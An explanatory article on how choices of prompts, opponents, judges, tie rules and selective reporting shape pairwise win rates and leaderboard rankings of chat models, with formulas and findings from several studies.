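# Researcher degrees of freedom in pairwise win-rate comparisons of chat models

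## What is a pairwise win rate, and which choices go into it?

A pairwise win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons in which a judge prefers one chat model's answers to another's. Chat models are language models trained to respond to people in conversation. Many of the requests they receive, such as drafting a letter, explaining an error message or suggesting a week of dinners, have no single right answer that software could check, so developers ask a judge which of two models' answers to the same request is better. Developers often publish the win rate when they release a new model, reporting, for example, that judges preferred it to its predecessor 54% of the time.

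A pairwise win rate depends only partly on the two models. Researchers also choose the requests, the opponent, the judge, the judge's instructions and how to count ties, and they decide which results to report. Most of these choices have several reasonable answers. Methodologists use the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the defensible choices that researchers can make when designing, analysing and reporting a study, even after seeing the results.

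### One comparison from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to compare a new model, A, with an older one, B. The developer first collects 500 prompts, and each model writes one answer to each prompt. A judge then reads the prompt and both answers, usually without the models' names, and gives a verdict that A is better, B is better, or the two tie. The judge may be a paid rater, a member of the public, or another language model (an "LLM judge"). An LLM judge follows written instructions that set out the criteria and the format of the verdict. In the last step, aggregation, the developer turns the 500 verdicts into one number.

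The usual formula counts a tie as half a win. With $W$ wins and $T$ ties in $n$ comparisons, the win rate is

$$w = \frac{W + T/2}{n}$$

If A wins 270 comparisons and loses 230, its win rate is 54%. It is also 54% if A wins 220, ties 100 and loses 180, with each tie counted as half a win. From that second set of results, a developer could also accurately report a win rate of 55% by dropping the ties (220 wins out of 400), or say that A "wins or ties" 64% of the time. Some judges return a probability or a degree of preference instead of a winner, and the win rate is then the average of those values.

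Another 500 prompts would have given a slightly different percentage. The standard error measures how much the result would typically move from one such sample to the next. If $t$ is the share of ties,

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{w(1-w) - t/4}{n}}$$

For a 54% win rate on 500 prompts without ties, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. The margin of a 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.4 points, so the result is compatible with anything from 49.6% to 58.4%, including an even match. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take roughly 2,400 prompts. If 100 of the 500 comparisons were ties and the win rate were still 54%, the margin would be 3.9 points, because a tie is closer to the average than a win or a loss.

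The formula assumes that each prompt is an independent draw. A developer who shows every pair to the judge twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time, collects 1,000 verdicts from only 500 prompts, and an error bar computed from 1,000 would be too short. $SE$ also leaves out the effect of everything that stayed constant during the run. A different judge, for example, might have produced a different win rate from the same answers. This omission is common. Messing (2026) surveyed ten benchmarks in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* and found none that estimated how much of the variation in its scores came from prompt wording or sampling settings.

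### Four benchmarks that use the method

Most of the research on win rates draws on four public benchmarks, which fill in the same steps differently.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced both benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. In its pairwise mode, an LLM judge sees each pair of answers in both orders. A model wins only if the judge prefers its answer both times, and contradictory verdicts count as a tie. The best-known MT-Bench score, however, is the average of the grades out of ten that GPT-4 gives to single answers, without comparing them to another model's.

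Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and here shortened to Arena, is a public website that opened in 2023. A visitor types any prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported that about 90,000 users had cast some 240,000 votes by January 2024. On a site of this kind, called a crowd arena, users rather than the developer supply the prompts and the verdicts.

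AlpacaEval uses a fixed list of 805 instructions and a fixed opponent, called the baseline model, instead of a crowd. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which GPT-4 Turbo is the baseline and the judge is also based on GPT-4 Turbo. For each instruction, the judge outputs the probability that it prefers the candidate model's answer to the baseline's, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. A later variant also corrects statistically for answer length.

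Arena-Hard is meant to produce Arena-like rankings without waiting for votes. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 Arena prompts, had a language model score them for qualities such as specificity and complexity, and kept 500 demanding ones. An LLM judge compares each candidate's answers with those of a strong baseline on a five-point scale, from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other. It judges each pair in both orders, which makes 1,000 judgments per model.

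### From win rates to ratings

A win rate describes a model and one particular opponent. 54% against a weak baseline is a poorer result than 54% against a strong one, and on Arena, where pairings vary, a plain average would reward a model for meeting easy opponents. Chiang and colleagues therefore estimate one strength score per model with the Bradley–Terry model, and Li and colleagues adopted it for Arena-Hard. It gives each model $m$ a strength $\xi_m$ and sets the probability that $m$ beats $m'$ at

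$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\xi_{m'} - \xi_m}}$$

To fit the model, the analyst finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. Only differences between strengths matter, so the analyst can set one strength to zero. Under the formula, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B 60% of the time (odds of 1.5 to 1) and B beats C 60% of the time, the predicted odds of A beating C are 2.25 to 1, or a 69% win rate, even if A and C were never compared directly.

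According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), that inference requires unbiased sampling, transitive preferences, and a path of comparisons linking every model to every other. Transitivity fails if judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, perhaps because each model has a different speciality. No set of strengths will then fit all three results. If every model is compared only with the same fixed opponent, such a cycle can't occur, and the Bradley–Terry score is just the win rate on another scale.

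Leaderboards usually print strengths in the units of the Elo system, familiar from chess. A rating gap of $\Delta$ points and an expected win rate $w$ convert into each other as follows:

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}} \qquad\qquad \Delta = 400 \log_{10}\frac{w}{1-w}$$

By this rule, a 54% win rate equals a lead of about 28 Elo points, 60% about 70 points and 75% about 191. On 500 prompts, the 28-point lead has a 95% interval from about −3 to +59. Arena originally ran a true Elo system and switched to Bradley–Terry because it estimates strength better, but kept the Elo scale. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so a rating can't be interpreted without knowing its anchor. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), an analysis of 1.8 million Arena votes, anchors the scale by setting one old version of GPT-4 at 1000.

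The same analysis counts both ordinary ties and "both are bad" votes as half a win for each side. Ratings computed from decisive votes alone correlated with the main ratings at 0.999, which suggests that the broad ordering does not depend much on how ties are counted. Adjacent models could still swap places, since a correlation across models of very different strength can stay near 1 when that happens.

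### Flexibility without bad intent

The worry about such choices comes from psychology. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) showed that a field can officially accept only a 5% rate of false positives, findings of effects that do not exist, and still produce far more of them, because researchers have latitude in how they collect, analyse and report data. Its simulations, excerpted in the course notes *Questionable research practices*, let an imaginary researcher choose among outcome measures, choose the sample size, include or leave out control variables, and report only some of the experimental conditions. The data were pure noise, and the simulations recorded how often at least one analysis was statistically significant.

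Each of the four has a counterpart in a win-rate study. The outcome measure corresponds to the judge and its criteria, and the sample size to the number of prompts or votes. A control variable might be answer length. An example of reporting a subset of conditions is a launch announcement that gives results only for coding and creative writing.

Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The garden of forking paths* that this problem can arise even when a researcher performs only one analysis, if the details of that analysis would have been different had the data been different. FORRT's *Garden of forking paths*, a glossary entry from an open-research training project, quotes their point that this happens "without the researcher having to perform any conscious procedure of fishing". The problem therefore doesn't require cheating, although the word "p-hacking", for trying analyses until one gives a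 significant result, can suggest that it does.

An honest team can move a win rate in its own favour even if it runs only one comparison and removes only bad data. For example, a team whose new model does badly on the mathematics prompts might read those prompts and remove a dozen that are garbled, but never check the cooking prompts, where the model did well and where just as many may be garbled. *People are missing the point on Wansink* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog, argues that treating all this as misconduct is harmful because critics end up accusing well-meaning scientists of cheating, and scientists who know they are not cheating conclude that their research must be fine.

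The choice of LLM judge is also a researcher degree of freedom. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) treats the choice of model in LLM-assisted research as a new degree of freedom, comparable to the choice of a statistical specification, because models that look equally accurate on benchmarks can disagree on individual cases and lead to different scientific conclusions.

One response to having many reasonable choices is a multiverse analysis, which Steegen and colleagues proposed in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016). The researcher runs every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results, which shows whether a conclusion holds under most combinations or depends heavily on the researcher's choices. There is good precedent for expecting the results to vary. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, points to a study in which 70 independent teams analysed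 the same brain-imaging dataset and reached systematically divergent findings. Yorke applies the same thinking to LLM judges and observes that many of the choices behind them are defensible, but that evaluators do not always report them fully.

### How the choices multiply

Set out in the order in which they come up, the main choices in a win-rate comparison look like this.

| Stage | What someone has to settle | Some defensible answers |
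|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Source, number, filtering | Real user requests; hand-written questions; only the difficult ones |
| Opponent | Which model, which version | The developer's previous model; a rival's newest; a standard baseline |
| Answers | System prompt, sampling settings, length limit | Factory defaults; the settings each developer recommends |
| Judge | Who or what decides | Domain experts; paid raters; the public; one LLM; a panel of LLMs |
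| Instructions | Criteria and format of the verdict | Overall helpfulness; accuracy first; reasons before the verdict, or a bare label |
| Order | Which answer comes first | Random order; both orders, averaged; both orders, with contradictions as ties |
| Scoring | Ties, strong preferences, length | Ties as half a win or dropped; strong preferences weighted or not; length control or none |
| Reporting | Which results to publish | The overall figure; selected categories; the best of several unreleased versions |

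Even a few reasonable options in each row produce many possible win rates. Three prompt sets, three judges, two rules for length and two for ties give 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 results, each of which a competent evaluator could defend. With two possible opponents, there are 72. The reader of a launch announcement normally sees only one, and cannot tell whether the developer chose that combination of options before the run or afterwards.

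### Why choosing afterwards inflates the score

Choosing which win rate to report after seeing the results can inflate the reported number, even when each result is unbiased. Each measured win rate is the true value plus some luck, and the highest tends to be one that benefited from luck. Singh and colleagues state this formally for Arena ratings. If there are at least two scores and they vary, the expected value of the highest exceeds that of a single score.

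If $k$ independent results share the same true value and have normally distributed errors with standard error $\sigma$, the highest overstates the true value by $c_k\sigma$ on average, where $c_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ standard normal draws. This factor is about 0.56 for two results, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. For two equally good models compared on 500 prompts, the true win rate is 50% and the standard error is 2.24 points. A developer who runs two independent comparisons and reports the better one will report 51.3% on average. With ten comparisons the average report is 53.4%, close to the 54% in the earlier example. The usual 95% interval gives little protection, because the chance that at least one win rate is significantly above 50% is about 22% with ten independent comparisons and about 60% with 36.

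The 36 results from the last section would not be independent. Many of them share prompts, and those that differ only in the tie rule also share every verdict. This overlap shrinks the gain from picking the best result, because shared luck raises or lowers all the results together, so they differ less from one another. If every pair of results has correlation $\rho$, the expected gain becomes $c_k\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At a correlation of 0.8, the best of ten results averages 51.5%, compared with 53.4% if they were independent.

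Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, studied a closely related case, in which a developer privately scores several versions of a model and submits the best. Under a range of plausible correlations, 27 related versions needed the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. An outsider can't narrow that range, because they know neither how many versions the developer tried nor how similar they were. Similarity is hard to determine even with the data. In one family of related models, Yang and Chen measured a correlation of 0.90 when they pooled all test questions, but 0.46 for the composite score by which the leaderboard would rank the models. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.90 would leave about a third of the gain expected from independent versions, while 0.46 would leave nearly three quarters.

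Real differences between setups increase the gain from picking the best one. Suppose the two models are equal on average over ten setups, but the true win rate varies between setups with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 3 points, because one judge prefers A's tone and one prompt set suits A's training. The variances add, so the gain becomes $c_k\sqrt{\sigma^2(1-\rho)+\tau^2}$. If the sampling errors still have a correlation of 0.8, the best of ten averages 54.9%. Using 5,000 prompts instead of 500 lowers this only to 54.6%. A result chosen this way will also replicate if the rerun uses the same setup, so a successful rerun does not show that the choice was harmless.

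Messing's experiments with Arena data suggest that this second component is large when an LLM does the judging. Three LLM judges scored 4,676 Arena comparisons under five wordings of the instructions, and Messing treated the average over all fifteen combinations of judge and wording as the truth. Conventional 95% intervals from a single combination covered that truth reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000, because the larger sample narrowed the interval around that combination's average rather than the average over all fifteen.

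Messing then estimated how much a developer could gain by trying 27 variants and publishing the best. The estimate used 3,464 votes per model, the median for a newly launched model on the live leaderboard. The expected gain was 10 Elo points with human votes and 41 with one LLM judge and one wording, enough to turn an even match into a 56% win rate. These figures treat the 27 tries as independent, so related variants would gain less. Differences between judges were the largest part of what a developer could exploit. Averaging over all three judges and five wordings cut the expected gain to 7 points, because the developer could no longer choose among the setups.

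## How much does the choice of prompts and opponent decide the winner?

Suppose a model beats a rival on 60% of coding prompts and 44% of writing prompts. On an even mix of the two it scores 52%, and its developer can announce a win. On a mix with one quarter coding it scores 48% and loses. Either mix can be reasonable, because a company has good reason to test mostly what its customers do, whether that is programming or drafting letters.

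The overall win rate is a weighted average. If category $k$ makes up a share $s_k$ of the prompts and the model wins $w_k$ of them,

$$w = \sum_k s_k w_k$$

In the example, moving a tenth of the prompts from writing to coding adds 1.6 points to the overall win rate, and the winner changes when coding reaches 37.5% of the set. The overall win rate always lies between the lowest and highest category win rates, so changing the mix can reverse the result only if each model wins at least one category.

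The language of the prompts can change which model wins. In *JudgeArena*, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) ran eight small open models through several benchmarks with one LLM judge. One benchmark has about 500 prompts, machine-translated into 23 languages, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the baseline in every language. Qwen3.5-9B won 57% of the comparisons in Chinese and 41% in Polish. The judge may be less reliable in one language than in the other, which could explain part of the gap. Still, a developer who tested in only one of these languages would report a win over Gemini in Chinese or a loss in Polish.

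A win rate also ignores how large each win is. If model A is ahead by 1 unit of Bradley–Terry strength on 70% of prompts and behind by 3 units on the other 30%, its expected win rate is 52.6%, even though its answers are 0.2 units worse on average. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) build on a proof that one vote per user can't recover the ranking by average quality, however many users vote. They show that repeated votes by the same user on the same task can recover it.

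### How prompt sets are built and filtered

The share of prompts in each category often follows from how the prompts were collected, without anyone choosing it directly. MT-Bench has ten hand-written questions in each of its eight categories, so coding counts for an eighth of the score regardless of how often people ask about code. Version 2.0 of Arena-Hard has 500 difficult technical prompts and 250 creative writing prompts, so creative writing makes up a third of the prompts.

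Sampling real requests avoids the question writer's preferences, but the sample reflects whoever uses the service. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted the prompts behind 135,634 Arena votes from 2025 by topic. About 30% concerned programming and software development. More than 1,000 were bare greetings such as "hi there", and voters picked a winner in 79% of those, although the answers often hardly differed. Users asked how many r's there are in "strawberry" 205 times. An analyst could reasonably remove the greetings and duplicates or keep them as part of real use.

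A developer's own logs can be skewed further, since people tend to keep using a product for what it does well. The prompt distribution, the user population and self-selection also influence the leaderboard of the French government's crowd arena, according to *compar:IA* (2026). Collecting prompts from complaints about an older model favours its successor, because the older model is already known to have done badly on them.

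Developers can also select "hard" prompts automatically, as Arena-Hard does. Li and colleagues first removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts. They grouped the rest into 4,000 topics and had GPT-4 Turbo count how many of seven qualities each prompt had: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. They discarded prompts with fewer than six of these qualities and topics that averaged below five, then drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics.

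This procedure favours technical work. Game development and mathematical proofs score high, while "Flirty Texting Strategies" scores low, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria may lean towards technical domains. Because the procedure draws two prompts from every topic, rare topics count as much as common ones. Harder prompts also tend to widen the gap between models. In the three pairs of models that Li and colleagues tested, the results became easier to tell apart as the prompts' quality score rose.

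Filtering is still useful because easy prompts reveal little about which model is better. Li and colleagues applied the same procedure to WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and compared 250 filtered prompts with 250 random ones. Rankings from the filtered prompts had a rank correlation of 0.92 with Arena's, compared with 0.46 for the random prompts. In a controlled comparison of prompt sets, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that Arena-Hard's prompts always matched Arena's ranking better than AlpacaEval's did (*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*). But both studies use Arena's ranking as the standard, so they show which prompts best predict the votes of Arena's users, and a law firm or a school might need a different set.

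### How far rankings move when the prompts change

Jung and colleagues ranked the models separately within each of 53 topics and compared each ranking with the overall one. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for topics such as home maintenance, but only 0.70 for web front-ends and 0.60 for data processing. None of the eight Claude models in the dataset made the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. Minimax-m1 was 19th overall but first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses. Smaller topics have noisier rankings because they have fewer votes, but luck is unlikely to explain minimax-m1's record in mathematics.

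Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, calculated how certain changes in model rankings across prompts are. They used Arena data on ten models and let each model's Bradley–Terry strength depend on the prompt's category tags.

| Model | Rank on complex coding prompts (95% interval) | Rank on creative prompts (95% interval) |
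|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 10 (10 only) | 1 (1 only) |
| Qwen-Max | 2 (1–3) | 9 (4–10) |

The ranks in the coding column depend on both the votes and the assumption that the effects of its six tags are additive. Many of the other differences between models were too uncertain to show which model was better. ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 were in the top five for all ten tags, which suggests that choosing the mix of prompts helps developers of specialist models much more than developers of generalist ones.

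*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) describes a system that ranks models separately for each prompt. It was tested on 41,507 Arena votes that were not used to train it. The ordinary leaderboard predicted these votes somewhat better than a coin flip, and taking the prompt into account added a further improvement several times as large.

Nearly tied models can change places after much smaller adjustments. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) tested this on five benchmarks that score answers as right or wrong rather than by pairwise preference. It changed the mix of questions according to how differently model families performed on them. On four of the benchmarks, nearly tied models swapped places more often than they did under random changes to the mix. For models within 5 percentage points of each other, the swap rate was 5 to 19 points higher.

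In an extreme case, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing two Arena votes, or 0.003% of the data, put a different version of GPT-4 in first place. In both votes the new leader had lost to a much weaker model, once on a question about packaging Python code and once on a request for C++ project ideas. Finding such votes takes a deliberate search. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) needed to remove only five well-chosen votes out of 57,477 to change the leader, but removing up to 30 at random barely affected the ranking. A team that reviews its lost comparisons and discards the prompts that seem unfair is doing a mild version of this search.

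When models differ widely in strength, their ranking is much more stable. Qwen3.5-9B came first of the eight models on every benchmark Lushtaku and colleagues ran, although its win rate ranged from 41% to 85%.

### Which opponent?

A developer can also change the win rate by choosing a different opponent. Qwen3.5-9B won 78% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, where the opponent is a 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. On Arena-Hard 2.0 it won 50%, against o3-mini on the technical prompts and Gemini 2.0 Flash on the creative ones. The prompts differed too, so these two figures don't show how much of the drop came from the opponent.

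In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and varied the opponent. They ranked 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0, using each model in turn as the baseline and five different LLM judges. They measured each ranking's agreement with Arena's using Kendall's tau, which runs from -1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one. The difference in tau between the best and worst baselines was 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. When every model played every other, the difference between the best and worst judges was 0.18.

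The strongest and weakest models made the worst baselines. With one judge, OpenAI's o3 beat all 21 other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave almost no information about how the others ranked. Models of middling strength worked best. Even so, Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that detecting a small difference between two candidates (a 55–45 split) would take roughly 1,000 to 1,400 prompts, more than the benchmark has.

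An opponent that is far too strong also makes gaps look smaller. By the Elo formula, two models 70 points apart score 50% and 60% against a baseline as good as the weaker one. Against a baseline 400 points stronger than the weaker one, they score 9% and 13%. A developer whose model trails a rival can therefore shrink a 10-point gap to 4 points by comparing both with a much stronger model. A developer who wants a high reported win rate can choose an old or weak opponent.

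### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Bradley–Terry scores assume transitive preferences, but overall results can form a cycle even if the judge is perfectly consistent on every prompt. Suppose a test set is one third coding, one third writing and one third mathematics, and the judge always ranks three models like this:

| Prompts | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | A | B | C |
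| Writing | B | C | A |
| Mathematics | C | A | B |

Suppose models A, B and C are compared on equal numbers of coding, writing and mathematics prompts. A beats B on coding and mathematics, B beats C on coding and writing, and C beats A on writing and mathematics, so each model wins one pairing with 67%. A ranks first when B is the baseline, scoring 67% to C's 33%. Similarly, B ranks first when C is the baseline, and C ranks first when A is the baseline. Each developer can therefore put its own model first by choosing the baseline.

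LLM judges also add inconsistencies. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested sets of three models on AlpacaEval's prompts. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 4% to 8% of prompts produced non-transitive verdicts, and the share was highest when all three models were of similar strength. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, the share was 21% to 23%. Position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, caused some of these verdicts, but others occurred even when the order of the answers made no difference.

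Xu and colleagues then compared 20 models with one another. They found no complete cycles in the overall win rates when they averaged both answer orders, and only rare ones when they assigned the order at random, but there were milder inconsistencies. For example, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o tied at 50% in a direct comparison, so they should have done equally well against Claude 3 Opus. But GPT-4 Turbo beat it 72% of the time and GPT-4o 68%, so GPT-4 Turbo ranks higher when Claude 3 Opus is the baseline.

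Deviations of this size were enough to change the models' rankings. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline, only 20% of the models kept the same rank with every baseline. On average, 61% kept their rank between any two baselines. These are strict measures, since they count a move of one place the same as a move of ten.

Xu and colleagues' remedy is a round robin, which compares every pair of models and combines the results with a Bradley–Terry model. With a correction for answer length, this raised Kendall's tau with Arena's ranking from 0.82 to 0.86. Because a round robin of 20 models needs 190 pairings instead of 19, they also propose a tournament that matches a new model with opponents near its level, which gave nearly the same rankings with far fewer comparisons. A round robin still requires choosing which models to include, and Oyarhoseini and colleagues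 found that removing an influential model can reorder many of the others.

### How the rival is configured

After naming the opponent, a developer still chooses its version, system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's request), sampling settings, length limit and, for some models, how much reasoning it does before answering.

The opponent's version alone can matter a great deal. In tests by Lushtaku and colleagues, Olmo-3-7B won 44% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, and the reasoning variant, Olmo-3-7B-Think, won 54%. A competitor could test against only the weaker one and truthfully say it had beaten "Olmo 3 7B". Length limits can also put a model at a disadvantage. Lushtaku and colleagues had to shorten some inputs for the EuroLLM models, which can process only 4,096 tokens (word fragments) at a time, and they advise caution about those scores.

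One line in a system prompt can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 44.5 on Arena-Hard without special instructions, 53.5 when told to give more detail and 37.5 when told not to use formatting. The advantage of extra detail disappeared after a statistical correction for style, but a comparison without that correction would favor a developer who tuned only its own model's prompt.

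*One prompt is not enough* (2026) simulated this kind of unequal treatment for embedding models, which convert text into numbers for uses such as search. One model rose from fifth place to third when it got its best prompt and the others kept their defaults. According to the paper, a well-meaning developer can cause the same distortion by reporting whichever prompt worked best during development.

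Evaluators can fairly configure a rival model in more than one way. They can use its default settings, which reflect what most customers get, or its developer's recommended settings, which show what the model can do. They can also equalize cost per answer, which may matter most to a business. The comparison becomes unfair when evaluators configure the two models by different rules, for instance if the new model reasons at length and the rival answers immediately.

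### When a tailored prompt set is fair

A developer accused of choosing favourable prompts can reply that every prompt set favours someone. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) support this view in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, where they argue that benchmark prompts are generally not a random sample of real use and that the right distribution depends on the application. Jung and colleagues give the example of a team building a tutoring app for teenagers, which would sensibly drop the software prompts and give more weight to school subjects. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) adds that a single global ranking can mislead even without manipulation, because users want different things.

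The same reasoning applies to opponents. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend using a natural baseline when there is one and drawing no conclusions about other pairs. In their example, researchers comparing a new training method with a similar existing one would use the newly trained model as the baseline. A company whose customers are deciding whether to upgrade can reasonably compare its new model with its old one, but the result doesn't show how the new model compares with a competitor's.

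To defend its prompts as matching a product's real use, the developer has to disclose where they came from, what period they cover, how it sampled them, and how many each filter removed. It should also say whether it set the sampling and filtering rules before seeing any verdicts, and whether it used the same prompts to train or tune the model. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders check this description, although privacy can prevent this for real customer requests.

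Developers may help readers most by reporting the win rate and number of prompts for each category, because readers can then apply their own weights. In the opening example, the win rate was 60% on coding prompts and 44% on the rest, so someone whose work is one-tenth coding could calculate a win rate of 45.6%, whatever mix of prompts the developer used.

A developer should report the opponent's exact version, the reason for choosing it, and the full settings of both models. Lushtaku and colleagues warn that evaluation settings can be tuned to make a particular method look good, and their software saves the configuration of every run in a file that can be published with the result. The developer also has to limit the claim to what was tested. "Preferred on 54% of our customers' coding requests" can be a fair summary of a tailored comparison, while "preferred 54% of the time" implies a much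 broader result.

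## Does a different judge name a different winner?

The winner can depend on who judges the answers, even if the prompts, the opponent and the answers stay the same. When Arena users voted on answers from nine models, Claude Opus 4 came seventh. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, showed the same answers to two LLM judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and both put it fourth. A judge made by OpenAI favoured Anthropic's models even more, so the higher rank may not be due to Anthropic's judges favouring Anthropic's own models.

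### Who can judge, and what they reward

Expert raters can check whether a contract clause or a piece of code is right, so they can give accuracy more weight than other judges do. They are also expensive and hard to bring together again. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decision tasks, relied on experts and cautions that another group would have produced different numbers. Adding newer models becomes impractical once the original experts are no longer available.

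Paid crowd workers cost less and follow the developer's guidelines, but they may not be able to check specialist claims, which gives fluent, confident answers an advantage. Members of the public usually judge answers to their own requests, so they know what they wanted, but nobody requires them to check the facts. Arena, then called LMArena, named tone, helpfulness, formatting and emotional resonance as components of its users' preferences. Arena (2026) has since launched a leaderboard that ranks models by factual accuracy as well as preference.

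LLM judges have preferences too. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that, according to Google's guidance, they can favour longer answers and those from related models, give too much weight to grammar and formatting, and miss incorrect or unsafe content. These preferences differ between models. Garg (2026) found in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* that language models trained to have different characters scored identical stories differently.

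Developers use LLM judges because the judges are cheap and, by some measures, agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites MT-Bench figures of 81–82% agreement between two people and 80–85% between GPT-4 and a person. Han and Kim paid about $157 for more than 50,000 verdicts, so a developer can easily afford to try several judges.

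### Five judges on the same 4,000 battles

Han and Kim used the 2025 release of Arena votes that Jung and colleagues had sorted by topic. They drew 4,000 battles, Arena's name for one prompt with two answers and a vote. The battles covered nine models in 33 pairings, and they kept only those in which the user had picked a winner. Five LLM judges from three companies compared the answers in every battle twice, once in each order. The judges could call a tie, and if a judge's two verdicts contradicted each other, the result counted as a tie, as on MT-Bench. Han and Kim preregistered the study, though they dropped a sixth judge after seeing some of the results.

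They expected the judges to disagree with many individual votes but still to rank the models much as the voters did. That can happen if the disagreements are random. If a judge reverses the human verdict on a random share $e$ of prompts, a human win rate $w$ becomes

$$w' = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2e)\left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If 35% of verdicts are reversed at random, a 60% win rate falls to 53%, so the better model still ranks first given enough prompts. Disagreements that consistently favour one model don't cancel out, and they can change the winner.

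The table shows how closely each judge matched the voters. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on individual battles beyond what chance would give, with 1 as perfect agreement. Kendall's tau compares the judge's ranking with the voters', and the next column expresses it as the number of model pairs, out of 36, that the judge ranked in the opposite order. The last column covers the 23 pairings in which the human votes had a statistically significant winner. It shows how many of these also had a significant winner under the judge, and how many of those winners matched the voters'.

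| Judge | Kappa | Tau | Pairs ranked the other way | Same winner as the voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | 7 of 14 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 4 | 20 of 21 |

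The median kappa was 0.22. The median tau was 0.67, below the 0.8 that Han and Kim had predicted. Kappa was low partly because of the study's design. The human votes included no ties, so every tie a judge called counted as a disagreement, and the judges called ties in 12% to 22% of battles.

GPT-6 Luna's judgments produced a significant result in 14 of the 23 pairings, but in seven of those the winner was the model that Arena's voters had rejected. A developer who used Luna as the only judge could have reported those seven results as wins.

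More prompts would not necessarily have helped. Han and Kim repeatedly drew smaller samples to see how many verdicts each judge needed to name the voters' winner at least 95% of the time. Luna did not reach 95% in 16 of the 23 pairings, even with up to 100 verdicts. For Haiku and Flash-Lite, 25 verdicts were enough in 22 pairings. Human votes needed 50 or more in eight pairings, so a well-matched LLM judge can be less noisy than individual users.

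A good judge can still score low in the table, because Arena votes record what users liked, and users can like a wrong answer. The two larger Anthropic judges agreed with voters less than the cheaper Haiku did, perhaps because they gave more weight to correctness than to presentation, but Han and Kim did not test this. They also ran Luna with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor match with the votes.

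### When two judges agree

A developer without human votes can repeat a comparison with a judge from another company and trust the result if the winner is the same. Han and Kim tested this check with the three cheapest judges: Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite. On average, 80% of a single judge's significant results matched the voters' winner, compared with 90% of the results that two judges shared.

All of that gain came from Luna. Haiku and Flash-Lite each matched the voters in 22 of 23 pairings and made the same mistake in the remaining one, so requiring them to agree changed nothing. When Han and Kim combined Luna with either of the others, the two judges agreed on a winner in only eight pairings, and seven of those were right. The second judge filtered out most of Luna's errors but left 15 pairings without a result. For a developer who already used Haiku, adding Luna would have lowered the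 share of correct results from 96% to 88%.

Without human votes, the developer can't tell which of these situations applies, because agreement between Haiku and Flash-Lite looks just like agreement between Haiku and Luna.

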